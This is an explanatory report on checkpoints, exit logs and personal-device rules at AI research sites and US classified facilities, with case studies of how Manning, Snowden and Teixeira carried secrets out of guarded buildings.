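# Checkpoints, exit logs and personal-device screening at AI research sites and other secure buildings

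## What a checkpoint can record and stop

A checkpoint is a place where guards or machines identify, record or inspect people and things before they pass. Government buildings that hold classified papers have checkpoints, as do airports, prisons, chip factories and some of the offices where companies develop artificial intelligence. The equipment usually includes a guarded gate, a card reader beside a door, lockers for phones and sometimes a table for searching bags. Some of it keeps out people and objects that are not allowed inside, and the rest creates records to consult later. The most common record is the badge log, which shows which pass opened which door and when.

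At an AI site the main worry is exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data by any route. The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The same offices also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which may be in code, in documents or in someone's head. The thief might be a burglar, a foreign hacker or an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who misuses it or is used by someone else. Insiders are hard to stop at a checkpoint because it mostly screens out people without permission, which insiders have.

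### One employee's day

Arrangements differ from site to site, but two documents give a fair picture. One is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a long catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The other applies that catalogue to AI: Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what a laboratory would need in order to withstand the most capable states. (SL5 is the top of a five-step scale of protection, and the text is a preliminary draft.)

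A site keeps a list of people with authorised access, gives each of them a badge or smart card, and is supposed to take off the list anyone who no longer needs to come in. When an engineer holds her badge to the reader at the outer gate, the gate opens and the system records the card number, gate and time. It doesn't record her bag or the phone and earphones in her pocket, which are logged only if the site keeps a separate register of items.

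An entry log can be wrong about who came in. A site may have a guard write names on a sheet, or it may use an automated system that captures the ID that the card provides, in the NIST wording given in CSF Tools' *Physical Protection*. The automated log identifies only the card, so if a colleague has borrowed it, the log will show the owner's name. If a stranger follows a cardholder through before the gate closes, which security people call tailgating or piggybacking, the log will have one line for two people.

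Careful sites concentrate their spending on the inner zone. Thiergart and colleagues call it the Red Zone, and it covers every room from which a person can reach protected information. At each entry point they recommend a vestibule with two interlocking doors, sensors against tailgating and more than one proof of identity, so that a borrowed badge alone is not enough to get in. These checks also produce a much better log, in which each entry ties a particular person to a particular minute with reasonable confidence.

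Once an employee is inside, the door log records nothing more about her until she leaves, so the site has to rely on other records. A printer can hold her pages until she identifies herself, which ties each print-out to a name. Administrators can cage the ports on her workstation or disable writing to portable drives. The draft standard requires two authorised people to be present in the Red Zone at all times. Anyone without the top clearance, including vendors, needs a continuous escort and a log of what they do there. No record covers what she reads on a screen and remembers, and most sites have no record of what she and a colleague say over lunch.

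A site may or may not record when staff leave. The NIST catalogue leaves many details for each site to fill in, including which entry or exit points to log. It is more specific about visitors, for whom it lists signature, form of identification, purpose of visit, the person visited, and times of entry and departure. If a site logs only arrivals for staff with permanent badges, it cannot work out how long they stayed, and an unusually long stay is one of the few things in a badge log that can suggest something is wrong. NIST's other examples are access outside working hours, repeated visits to areas a person does not normally use, and doors opened out of sequence.

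A site can also check what the engineer carries out. NIST describes security checks at the perimeter for the exfiltration of information or the removal of equipment, and lets the organisation decide how often and how randomly to make them. Few sites seem to be required to adopt this control. In the listing by Open Security Architecture, a neighbouring control on access to computer rooms is labelled "High", for systems with the most at stake, while the exit check has no label. Under a control reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 PE-16*, a site authorises and records the system components that enter and leave, so there is a record of a server drive but not of a memory card the engineer bought herself.

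### Why searching people in differs from searching them out

The nuclear industry clearly separates the purposes of entry and exit searches. According to a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, guards search people, packages and vehicles on the way in for firearms, explosives and incendiary devices that could be used for sabotage or to help with a theft, and on the way out for concealed nuclear material. The regulation, as FindLaw prints it, requires guards to search packages before they enter an area that holds such material, and to search every individual, package and vehicle before it leaves, unless the exit leads straight into another such area. A related rule in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, calls for barriers that channel people towards the exit control points, and allows removal only of authorised material in confirmed forms and amounts.

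Stolen data is harder to detect than stolen plutonium, which is scarce, gives off radiation, and whose loss shows up in a stocktake. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a full memory card looks and weighs the same as an empty one. An exit search for data therefore has to either find a prohibited object or read what is on a permitted one. Reading is slow, and it is intrusive when the object is someone's phone.

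Entry checks therefore prevent much of what one might expect exit checks to catch. If nobody brings in a camera, a recorder or blank storage, guards have much less to look for when people leave, and a guard can refuse a phone without judging what is on it. At entry, guards also need to look for devices that could be planted inside, much as they would search for explosives, because someone who plants one need not carry anything out. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, notes in its study of how to protect model weights that a USB cable costing $180 can give full remote control of a device.

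### Four policies for personal devices

Personal electronic devices are phones, watches, laptops, earphones and similar items that belong to the person, not the site. Sites deal with these devices in four ways, often combining a lenient rule at the gate with a strict one further in.

Under a **leave-outside rule**, staff put their devices in a locker before they enter. Secure rooms for US government intelligence work rely on this rule, and RAND recommends a ban on devices near the weights at the fourth of its five security levels. Thiergart and colleagues allow no wireless devices in the Red Zone. The rule is simple, and nobody has to judge whether a particular phone is safe. But someone who has left a phone in a locker may still be carrying another device, so the site also depends on staff being honest or on screening that can find a small object on a person.

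A site can **register** the devices it admits by recording each one's make, serial number and owner. NIST similarly prohibits portable drives that have no identifiable owner, because the organisation can assign responsibility to an owner. Registration adds the device to the log beside the person and the time. It stops nothing by itself, since a registered phone can still take photographs, but it helps an investigator find out later who had which device.

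Employers can restrict personal devices by having the owners install a program that switches off the camera, the microphone or file transfer on site. This suits workplaces where people need to be reachable. The program covers only the functions it controls and only the devices that have it installed, and employees have to accept their employer's software on their own property.

Under an **inspection** policy, staff examine the device itself, usually on exit. They may glance at recent photographs, or specialists may carry out forensic extraction, copying the stored data for later study. Inspection is the only policy that deals with what is on the device. However, the examiner sees a great deal of the employee's private life along with anything that belongs to the employer, and the examination comes late, because a phone with a signal can send a picture long before its owner reaches the door.

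### What there is to take, and how it gets out

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists weights, proprietary algorithms and training data as assets to protect. Thiergart and colleagues add a model's inputs, which an enemy could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could use to reconstruct some of the model's capabilities. At a checkpoint, four things matter most: weights, code, algorithmic insights and conversations.

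According to RAND, someone who steals a model's weights can use them at once, needing only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows how stealing an insight differs, using the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the idea before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on, provided they had the computers and engineers to use it. The same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in a code repository, a slide deck and the memories of the people who worked it out, and each copy needs a different kind of protection.

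The routes out are these:

| Route | What it can carry | Does it pass a door? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage media | Anything digital, weights included | Yes, as an object |
| Paper | Notes, diagrams, stretches of code | Yes, as an object |
| Photographs | Screens, whiteboards, documents | Yes, if the camera carries them out; no, if a phone sends them from inside |
| Sound | Conversations, meetings | A recorder does; a live call does not |
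| Memory | Insights, small pieces of code | Yes, but with nothing to inspect |
| Network | Anything digital, weights included | No |

A checkpoint can fully cover only the first two rows. It can cover photographs and sound recordings if the device stays offline until its owner leaves. It can't stop data from leaving over the network, so a site has to rely on controls inside its computers and on the wires between them. The draft standard also asks for soundproofing, no windows except where safety codes require them, and shielding against the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off.

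Checkpoints also don't cover work done away from the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI research also takes place in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues. The attacks they list include reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder and elicitation, which means getting people to reveal information in conversation. They also include former employees, who left months earlier and took their knowledge with them.

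### The arithmetic of size

How much a route matters depends heavily on the size of what is stolen. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. That fits on a memory card weighing less than a gram, and sending it over a 1 gigabit per second network link takes about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per parameter, the size and the transfer time both double. These sizes are consistent with RAND's estimate that frontier weights reach terabytes.

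An hour of speech takes up far less space. At 16 kilobits per second, which is enough for a clear voice recording, it comes to roughly 7 megabytes, so one terabyte would hold nearly sixteen years of continuous speech. A design note is only a few kilobytes. Code falls in between. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines that need tens of thousands of lines. At about 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines make about 2 megabytes, which is too much for anyone to memorise but fits easily on any storage device.

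RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent, and on a network this is right. A security team can notice two hours of traffic at full speed, and a site can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At a cap of 1 megabit per second, the terabyte would take about 93 days to send, the hour of speech less than a minute, and a five-kilobyte note 0.04 seconds. Any cap that lets people do any work at all will also let a note through.

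The large size of model weights does little to help a checkpoint catch them, since a memory card holding a terabyte is no bulkier than the same card holding one photograph. But a thief still needs a device and has to copy the weights onto it, and RAND puts much of its effort into preventing that copying. It observes that most people who use weights don't need to read the whole file, so a site can give them a software interface that resists copying. The exit check is a second line of defence against the theft of weights if that interface holds, but if it fails, the check has to find something the size of a fingernail. Paper and photographs are hardly a concern, because a terabyte printed at 3,000 characters a page would fill hundreds of millions of pages.

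Insights have no such protection on either side. RAND remarked in 2024 that an architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most important insights lack what they call a "size defense". Experts at their workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, and said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

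## How United States classified facilities control people, phones and storage media

The US government has spent decades protecting secrets that people can photograph, carry out on a disc, overhear or remember, and several proposals for securing AI laboratories borrow its rules. The strictest of these rules cover sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the accredited rooms or buildings where the country handles its most restricted intelligence. They are based on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), is only a few pages long. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*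 (2021) gives the working detail.

Companies that hold classified material for the government follow a separate industrial security rule, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned that rule from a manual into a regulation. The department also has orders on mobile devices, including one for the Pentagon.

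Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, writes in *Modernizing the Secure Area* that the private sector has over ten thousand secure areas. He says most people would notice nothing unusual about them except the strange locks, heavy doors and absence of phones.

### Approving the room

Nobody may process, store, use or discuss this kind of intelligence in a room until an accrediting official has approved it. Approval is meant to catch rooms that seem secure but have a flaw, such as a thin wall or a cable nobody has accounted for. The specifications warn officials not to rely on manufacturers' claims that their prefabricated rooms meet SCIF standards. An official reviews the construction plans and operating procedures, has the finished room inspected, and arranges further reviews at least every five years. The site's own security officer inspects it every year.

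A site that can't meet a standard may apply for a waiver. Under ICD 705, the head of an agency can delegate the power to grant waivers to one senior official, who can't be the official who accredits the rooms. An accrediting official under pressure to open a room therefore can't excuse its defects alone. Other agencies must accept a SCIF that has no waiver, so one agency's lax approval could expose another agency's secrets.

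Older rooms are a weak point because ICD 705 lets a SCIF keep to the standards in force when it was last accredited. Fisher describes a January 2025 memorandum that told every SCIF to meet the current requirements by the end of 2028. *Leasing SCIF Space*, by the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), also reports an update on radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats and calls it the largest change to the standards in 15 years. According to the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), the government loosened the 2028 timetable in May 2026 by withdrawing its demand for compliance plans, and the 2021 specifications remain the baseline until a revision is issued.

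### Letting people in

The main threat at the door is an impostor. Under the specifications, the ideal control is recognition by a cleared colleague at the entrance. Where no one can watch the door continuously, a machine must check two of three things: a badge, a personal number, or a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The manufacturer must certify that the system admits an unauthorised person no more than once in 10,000 tries and turns away an authorised one no more than once in 1,000. If 500 people each came through four times a day, the second limit would allow two wrongful refusals a day.

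These figures don't cover insiders, whom the machine correctly admits. To address part of that problem, security staff must take people off the access list when they change jobs or leave, or when the government suspends their access, so that a former employee's badge stops working. To guard against tailgating, an employee who lets someone else in must first check that the other person has access.

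The site keeps records of badges, access levels and entries. The specifications don't mention exits, so a SCIF could apparently comply without recording when anyone left. The site keeps two years of records on people removed from the system, and generally five years of records on security incidents.

Visitors might see or hear classified information, by accident or on purpose. A visitor shows government identification and signs a log much like the one in the NIST catalogue, but with citizenship added. The site keeps the log for two years after its last entry. Staff check the visitor's clearance in a database. Until they confirm it, the visitor may enter only with an escort and may not see or discuss anything classified. Escorts watch uncleared people the whole time, and a light or sign alerts everyone else in the room to their presence. Firefighters and paramedics enter immediately, with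 an escort if practical, and sign a statement afterwards if they saw classified material.

### Two reasons to keep phones out

In May 2018 the Pentagon ordered people to switch off their mobile devices and leave them in containers before entering areas where staff handle or discuss classified information. Nextgov's *Pentagon Bans Personal Devices from Classified Areas* (2018) reports that the order covers phones, laptops, tablets, smartwatches and anything else with its own power source that can transmit, store or record data. Every secure area must have storage for devices outside it, according to Stars and Stripes' *Mattis won't ban cellphones from Pentagon*. Fitness trackers are allowed if they have no camera, recorder, or cellular or wireless internet connection. Defense One's *DOD tightens rules on personal mobile devices* (2018) lists fines and the loss or delay of a security clearance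 among the penalties.

Such a ban guards against both the phone's owner and outsiders. The owner may photograph a document or record a meeting. Stars and Stripes reports that Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, worried mainly about phones recording what people said or showed in secure rooms. Someone outside may also take control of the phone and listen through it without the owner knowing. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) is closer to this second concern. It warns that portable devices can interact with other information systems and "enable hostile attacks", and it bars radio transmitters unless a competent authority has assessed them as low risk and the accrediting official agrees.

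Phone lockers protect much better against outsiders who listen through an employee's hacked phone than against employees themselves. The phone's owner is usually honest and will leave it in the locker in the corridor. Lockers do little to stop an employee who carries a second device in her pocket.

An ordinary desk phone can transmit sound from a room even when its handset is down, and the SCIF specifications presume that any model without official approval does so until technicians show otherwise. The basic soundproofing standard for walls makes loud speech faint and unintelligible outside, but it is meant only to prevent accidental overhearing and doesn't stop a phone inside the room from transmitting what it picks up.

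Switching off a phone's microphone and camera may not be enough. According to an Air Force manual on SCIFs, hosted by the building design library WBDG, a phone's motion sensor can record what someone types nearby. This is a good argument for keeping phones in lockers rather than relying on a program that disables a few functions.

The ban is a daily inconvenience for workers. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new restrictions on cell phones*, an Associated Press report, describes them huddled near doorways and in the courtyard to find a signal.

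### Who may bring a device in

Some people need a device inside, so the SCIF specifications sort portable electronics by what they can do.

| Risk | What puts a device in this group | Examples | Condition for entry to a US SCIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It cannot record or transmit | Calculator, receive-only radio | The accrediting official may allow it as it is |
| Medium | It can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable those features | Voice-only mobile phone, tablet | Someone must first reduce the risk to low |
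| High | Reducing the risk is complex or impossible | Smartphone, camera, Bluetooth device | Government or contractor property, for official business, once the risk is low |

An agency that admits medium- or high-risk devices must run a formal approval process and train the users every year. Each user also signs an agreement that the government may seize the device for physical and forensic examination and won't pay for damage or lost data. Registering serial numbers, labelling approved devices and installing equipment to detect transmitters are optional.

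One agency's approval of a device does not bind any other agency. SCIFs abroad, where the specifications are written for greater danger, ban personally owned devices altogether. Anyone who leaves an approved device unattended outside the United States cannot bring it back into a SCIF, because someone could have altered it.

PBS reports that the Pentagon order made no exceptions for personal phones but allowed some senior officials to use government phones in secure spaces if technicians could disable the camera, microphone and wireless functions. ExecutiveGov's *New policy addresses mobile device use in secure DoD spaces* summarises another Defense Department policy, under which officials had to justify each approval by mission needs such as command and control, testing or research.

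Medical devices have a separate approval process. A hearing aid has a microphone and often a radio, so it raises the same concerns as a phone, but its owner can't leave it in a locker and still work. Security staff must at least review the device for technical problems before the accrediting official approves it. Approval must also comply with the Rehabilitation Act, which bars the federal government from discriminating against disabled people. The specifications don't list acceptable devices, so approval depends on the agency's own review.

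### Sealing a phone instead of searching it

Sealing a phone in a closed bag or container temporarily prevents harmful use and avoids the intrusion of a search, because nobody reads the phone's contents.

A Faraday bag has a conductive lining that blocks radio signals. When Air Force One left Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, White House staff had reporters put the phones they had used in China into Faraday bags and leave them there until the plane landed in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Reporters face rare phone restrictions on Air Force One*.

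While a signal-blocking bag stays shut, an outsider can't use the phone inside to listen live. But the phone may still record sound and send the recording once someone opens the bag, and the bag does nothing about pictures the owner took earlier. The bag also helps only if someone other than the owner controls when it is opened, or if a seal shows whether the owner has opened it.

Builders can apply the same principle to a whole room. ODNI's 2010 standard calls for radio shielding in a SCIF only where a specialist judges it necessary, so Fisher's description of a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, an enclosure that keeps radio signals in, seems too strong as a general one. Some SCIFs must therefore depend on the phone ban more than others.

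### Searching people on the way in and out

Inspections are meant to stop people from bringing in prohibited items or taking out classified ones. Under the current industrial rule, set out in eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, a contractor that stores classified material must have a system "to deter and detect" its unauthorised introduction or removal. The contractor must post conspicuous notices at the relevant entrances and exits, warning people that they are subject to inspection, unless they are unlikely to have access to classified material there. It may inspect only in buildings or areas where classified work takes place, and it must take legal advice when writing its procedures. The notices presumably help the contractor if an employee later objects, because they make inspection a known condition of entry.

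The company decides how many people to inspect, how often and where, in line with its contract and "operational efficiency", and it may use any suitable method of random sampling. It can also drop further controls if technical means can reasonably prevent unauthorised removal. The rule's example is an intrusion detection system, which is an odd choice because an alarm would catch a burglar at night but not an employee leaving work with a document.

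Searches at SCIFs are similarly discretionary. Visitors, regular occupants and their possessions "may be subject to" screening and inspection, under written procedures that the accrediting official has approved. Stars and Stripes reports that the 2018 order had police at the Pentagon randomly inspect sensitive locations for personal devices. By contrast, guards at sites that handle weapons-grade nuclear material search everyone on the way out, as the last section described.

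Suppose guards search one person in twenty, chosen at random. Someone who takes out one item on one day has a 5 per cent chance of being searched. Someone who takes out a page every day has a 64 per cent chance of at least one search over twenty working days and a 95 per cent chance over sixty. If guards find the item in only half of their searches, the chance of being caught within twenty days is about 40 per cent.

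Random inspection therefore works best against people who take material out over many trips. Stealing paper documents often requires repeated trips, but a single storage card can hold everything a thief wants. When one trip is enough, random inspection is useful mostly as a deterrent, and neither set of rules includes a measure of how often it deters theft.

### Permission to carry material out

Classified material sometimes has to leave the building for legitimate reasons. Guards cannot easily tell an authorised courier from a thief by sight, so they rely on written authority. A contractor must give appropriate authorisation to employees who need to take classified material through designated entry or exit points, and it needs written permission from the government customer before sending Top Secret material elsewhere.

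A courier carries an identification card with her photograph and the company's name. The company inventories the package before she leaves and again when she returns, and she takes a copy of the inventory with her. The inventory protects against loss as well as theft. For an overnight journey, the company must arrange storage in advance at a government site or another cleared company, and she can't leave the package in a hotel safe.

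Classified material is harder to carry through airports, where screeners expect to open bags. On commercial flights, the courier carries a letter that states her name, date of birth, height and weight, describes the material and the route, and gives a security officer's name and telephone number. The letter asks screeners not to open the package. They can X-ray it, but if they want to look inside, she must tell them that it contains classified information and can't be opened. Only customs or other government officials can require her to open it. Screeners otherwise rely on the letter and the X-ray image.

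Contractors also number each Top Secret item, keep receipts as it moves and take an inventory every year. Two authorised people must destroy it together, so that one person can't record a document as destroyed and keep it. An inventory can reveal missing paper but not copied files. Top Secret files on an approved computer system don't need individual numbers, because the contractor may use other controls to account for them.

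SCIFs must have procedures for controlling storage media entering and leaving, but the specifications leave those procedures to a separate directive on computer security. Much of the protection has to come from the computers themselves, and its failure was central to the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden.

### Closing up at the end of the day

End-of-day checks deal mostly with carelessness, such as an unlocked safe or a report left on a desk. Contractors must check at the end of each working day that all classified material and its containers are secure. A company that works in shifts checks after the last shift that took material out of storage, and one that runs round the clock is exempt. Defense Department staff record the check on form SF 701, according to STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025). Without a proper check, staff may not promptly notice that material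 is missing or badly stored, and the facts become harder to establish as time passes, according to ATO Pathways' *End-of-Day Checks*.

The last person to leave a SCIF switches on the alarm, and the system records who switches it on and off. Ordinary badge readers can't secure an empty SCIF, which also needs an approved combination lock. Staff treat every alarm as an unauthorised entry until someone resolves it, and a cleared person must normally arrive within 60 minutes to look inside. The alarm records are useful after a theft because they show who was first in and last out and whether anyone opened the room at an unusual hour, but they don't show an employee who copies a file at midday and leaves with everyone else.

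### What depends on trust

The government investigates people before it clears them. Cleared staff can then read whatever their work requires, and on most days they will probably leave without a search. Contractors must tell them not to discuss classified information on unsecured phones or in public places, but no guards are present outside work, so the government relies on employees to follow the rule.

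Guards cannot inspect what someone remembers. The rules can limit how much an employee learns, because a company may share classified information only with cleared employees who need it for their work. The government can threaten an employee's clearance or prosecute her if she reveals the information, but it cannot take back what she knows when she changes jobs.

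## Manning, Snowden and Teixeira: secrets carried out of guarded buildings

The people behind three of the best-known leaks of US secrets had all passed government background checks, and each took classified material out of a guarded building. Chelsea Manning was an army intelligence analyst in Iraq. Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Jack Teixeira maintained computers for the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. The cases can be compared by what was checked at the door, what was carried out, what records existed, how officials found out and what they changed afterwards.

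### Chelsea Manning: discs from a secure room in Iraq

Manning arrived at a forward base in Iraq in October 2009 and worked in a SCIF. The judgment in her appeal, FindLaw's *United States v. Manning*, gives the fullest account of what she removed. A military appeals court upheld her conviction in May 2018, according to the Knight Institute's *United States v. Manning* (2018).

One day at work, Manning copied thousands of reports of military incidents in Iraq and Afghanistan onto a compact disc. She carried the disc to her quarters, loaded the files onto her own laptop and moved them to a memory card. In January 2010, while on leave in Maryland, she uploaded them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Over the next few months she used discs again to copy a diplomatic cable about a dispute involving Iceland, 700 assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, a report on an airstrike,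 and State Department cables in bulk.

Forensic evidence indicated that Manning downloaded about 250,000 of the cables. She pleaded guilty to passing on more than 75 of them, a number that reflects how prosecutors framed the charge. WikiLeaks later published about 250,000. If the average cable were 5 kilobytes of text, the whole set would take up about 1.25 gigabytes and fit on two ordinary compact discs.

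The court's narrative mentions no search of Manning on her way out of the SCIF. In online chats with Adrian Lamo, a hacker, she wrote that she had used a rewritable disc that previously held music, and that colleagues openly carried discs to and from the classified machines. She was describing her own success to a stranger and may have exaggerated, but the number of discs she took out makes her account of lax habits believable. A guard who looked in her bag would have seen the kind of disc that, by her account, everyone carried.

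The network Manning copied from had an air gap, meaning it was not connected to outside networks and people had to carry data in or out. An air gap protects against remote hackers, but not against a cleared user whose computer can write to a disc.

Manning had promised in writing not to put unauthorised software on the network. In March 2010 she added Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk in the background, and used it to bypass the State Department's portal, where she would have had to click through to each cable. Her lawyers argued that she had not exceeded her access because only a technical restriction could limit it. The judges disagreed, and the signed promise helped to convict her, although it had not prevented her from running Wget.

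Investigators later used traces of the downloads on Manning's computers to work out what she had taken, but nobody seems to have acted on those traces at the time. WikiLeaks published the Icelandic cable soon after she sent it and a video of a helicopter attack in April 2010, but the authorities learned who the source was only because she told Lamo. They began chatting on 20 May, and he reported her on 25 May. According to the U.S. Army (2011) charge sheet, her detention began on 29 May. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years, and in January 2017 President Barack Obama commuted the sentence to time served plus 120 days.

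The Defense Department's most direct response was to disable writing to removable media, such as discs, on most computers on its secret network. It kept the function for a minority whose work required it. In October 2011 Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats.

### Edward Snowden: an administrator's access

The US government has charged Snowden, but he has been in Russia since June 2013 and no court has tried him. He has said publicly that he was the source of the disclosures. The most detailed official account, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), is openly hostile to him. Committee staff didn't interview him or his colleagues, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The review's description of the copying deserves more weight than its description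 of his character because it draws on the NSA's forensic work.

Snowden began downloading files in bulk in July 2012, when he was a systems administrator at the NSA's centre in Hawaii. He used two tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators' legitimate work, including Wget, the program Manning had installed against the rules. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. He also got several colleagues to give him their security credentials, which let him open files he couldn't reach himself. One of those colleagues later lost a security clearance and resigned.

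The NSA's monitoring was far more extensive than the army's door checks in Iraq. The agency logged every action on its ordinary desktop workstations while they were connected to the network, and it had alerts for abnormal traffic. But Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the volume he copied set off no alert. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held much more than other people's and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

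At the time, NSA Hawaii was replacing desktop computers with terminals that only displayed a session running on a central server. Snowden asked for a desktop computer that ran such a session, a common halfway arrangement that needed no special approval. According to the House Intelligence Committee, this opened a loophole that he used to remove files, though censors have blacked out much of the detail. The published chapter on the removal covers workstations and networks, not guards or exits. Snowden has since said he carried the files on small memory cards.

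In March 2013 Snowden moved to a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in a different NSA building. His new desk had no halfway workstation, so he went back after hours to his old one, a twenty-minute drive away. The committee found that he had no work reason to go there. If the doors recorded his badge, the log would have shown two of NIST's warning signs, an unusual hour and an unusual place. The hour alone would have been a weak clue, because he was chronically late and often arrived in the afternoon. The visits to a building where he no longer worked were a much stronger clue, but someone would have had to compare the log with his new assignment to notice.

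On 15 May Snowden asked for two weeks' unpaid leave, citing medical reasons, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, the first Monday after his leave ran out. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first of the documents. Snowden had been downloading documents for more than ten months.

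### How many files Snowden took

Officials have given several totals, and Snowden disputes them. *Classified Pentagon Report* (2014), from the conservative outlet TheBlaze, put the number at nearly 2 million documents, citing a classified Pentagon briefing to members of Congress. The House committee's figure of more than 1.5 million, from two classified networks, excludes 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an army message system. Including them gives almost 1.9 million, so the two figures may differ partly because of whether analysts counted blank documents.

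The Defense Department's Inspector General also gives a figure of about 1.5 million documents, for August 2012 to May 2013. This is probably the same estimate, not an independent count. Snowden has said that he took far fewer, and that investigators counted every document he had touched.

The committee adds that by August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million documents, or fewer than 1,500. The number published is weak evidence of the number taken, and outsiders can't check the 1.5 million figure. The dispute hardly matters for a checkpoint, since one small memory card could hold any of these totals.

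### Two-person control and the other NSA reforms

After June 2013 the NSA drew up 40 measures, called Secure-the-Net, to tighten control over its computers, data and staff. Its director wanted them finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check, which led to the report *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The government released a redacted version in June 2017 after a records request, according to Government Executive (2017).

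The auditors examined the seven measures they thought dealt with the highest risks. These measures concern privileged users, who have more access than ordinary work requires, and data transfer agents, who may move data with removable media.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of administrator roles | Done, with several tiers of access |
| Count the system administrators | Done, and the NSA withdrew privileges from people who didn't need them |
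| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, and missing for some high-risk users |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully done |
| Cut the number of privileged users | Not done, and the number rose once people re-enrolled |
| Cut the number of data transfer agents | Not done, and the number rose for a year after the new baseline |

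The NSA applied two-person control, which requires two authorised people to act together, to the rooms that house its servers. The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The agency had also issued no guidance on managing keys. Locked racks matter less when two people are always present, but they provide a second barrier if one person looks away or helps the other.

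Two-person control of machine rooms would not have directly obstructed Snowden, who used a workstation. The last three measures in the table applied most closely to how he took the files, and the NSA had carried those out least well. Before the leak it didn't know how many data transfer agents it had, because it kept the list by hand and the file had become corrupted. In January 2014 it required everyone who wanted the role to apply again. It then compared the number of applications with its old, unsupported estimate and declared that it had reduced the number of agents.

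In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story", stressed how quickly it had had to act, and argued that no single measure could remove the threat from insiders. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the agency had been working in a hurry but still concluded that it had reported partly completed measures as complete. The audit's four sites were not a statistical sample and did not include Hawaii. Redactions also hide how many privileged users and transfer agents the NSA had, so readers can't tell whether the increases were large.

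### Jack Teixeira: notes and printed pages

Teixeira worked in an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. He needed access to a top-secret network to maintain it, and that access also let him read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) gives the FBI's assessment that he began posting secrets as early as February 2022 on Discord, a social media platform. At first he posted paragraphs he had rewritten. Around January 2023 he moved on to photographs of documents with Top Secret markings. He had reportedly become afraid of being caught transcribing at work, so he took the documents home and photographed them.

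Colleagues and supervisors noticed him at least four times:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence on top-secret websites and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him write on a sticky note while reading intelligence products. Someone told him to shred it, but nobody checked what the note contained or whether he destroyed it. His supervisor and a colleague recorded the incident in a memorandum.
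- On 25 October he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others himself, apparently with top-secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his research and wrote a second memorandum.
- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again, and the unit wrote a third.

Security officials received only a much-reduced account of this, without the memoranda. The investigators found that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew, although they were aware of their duty to do so. Some members of the unit feared that security staff would "overreact". According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the investigation found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking. They did know, however, that he was reading material he had no need to read, which was already reportable.

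The building had few other safeguards that could have caught him. On night shifts with no intelligence mission, the only people there were a crew of three, who mainly watched the air conditioning and answered the phones, and one of them might work alone for hours at a time. The site had no permission controls on printing, so anyone on the shift could print large numbers of top-secret pages. Members of the wing also told inspectors that people often followed each other through doors and that nobody enforced badge-wearing on the operations floor, so an entry log would have been unreliable.

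The leak came to light in April 2023, after the images had spread from Teixeira's chat group to other social media sites. FBI agents arrested him on 13 April. Logs of the documents he had opened helped tie him to the leak but, as in Snowden's case, had not prevented it. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

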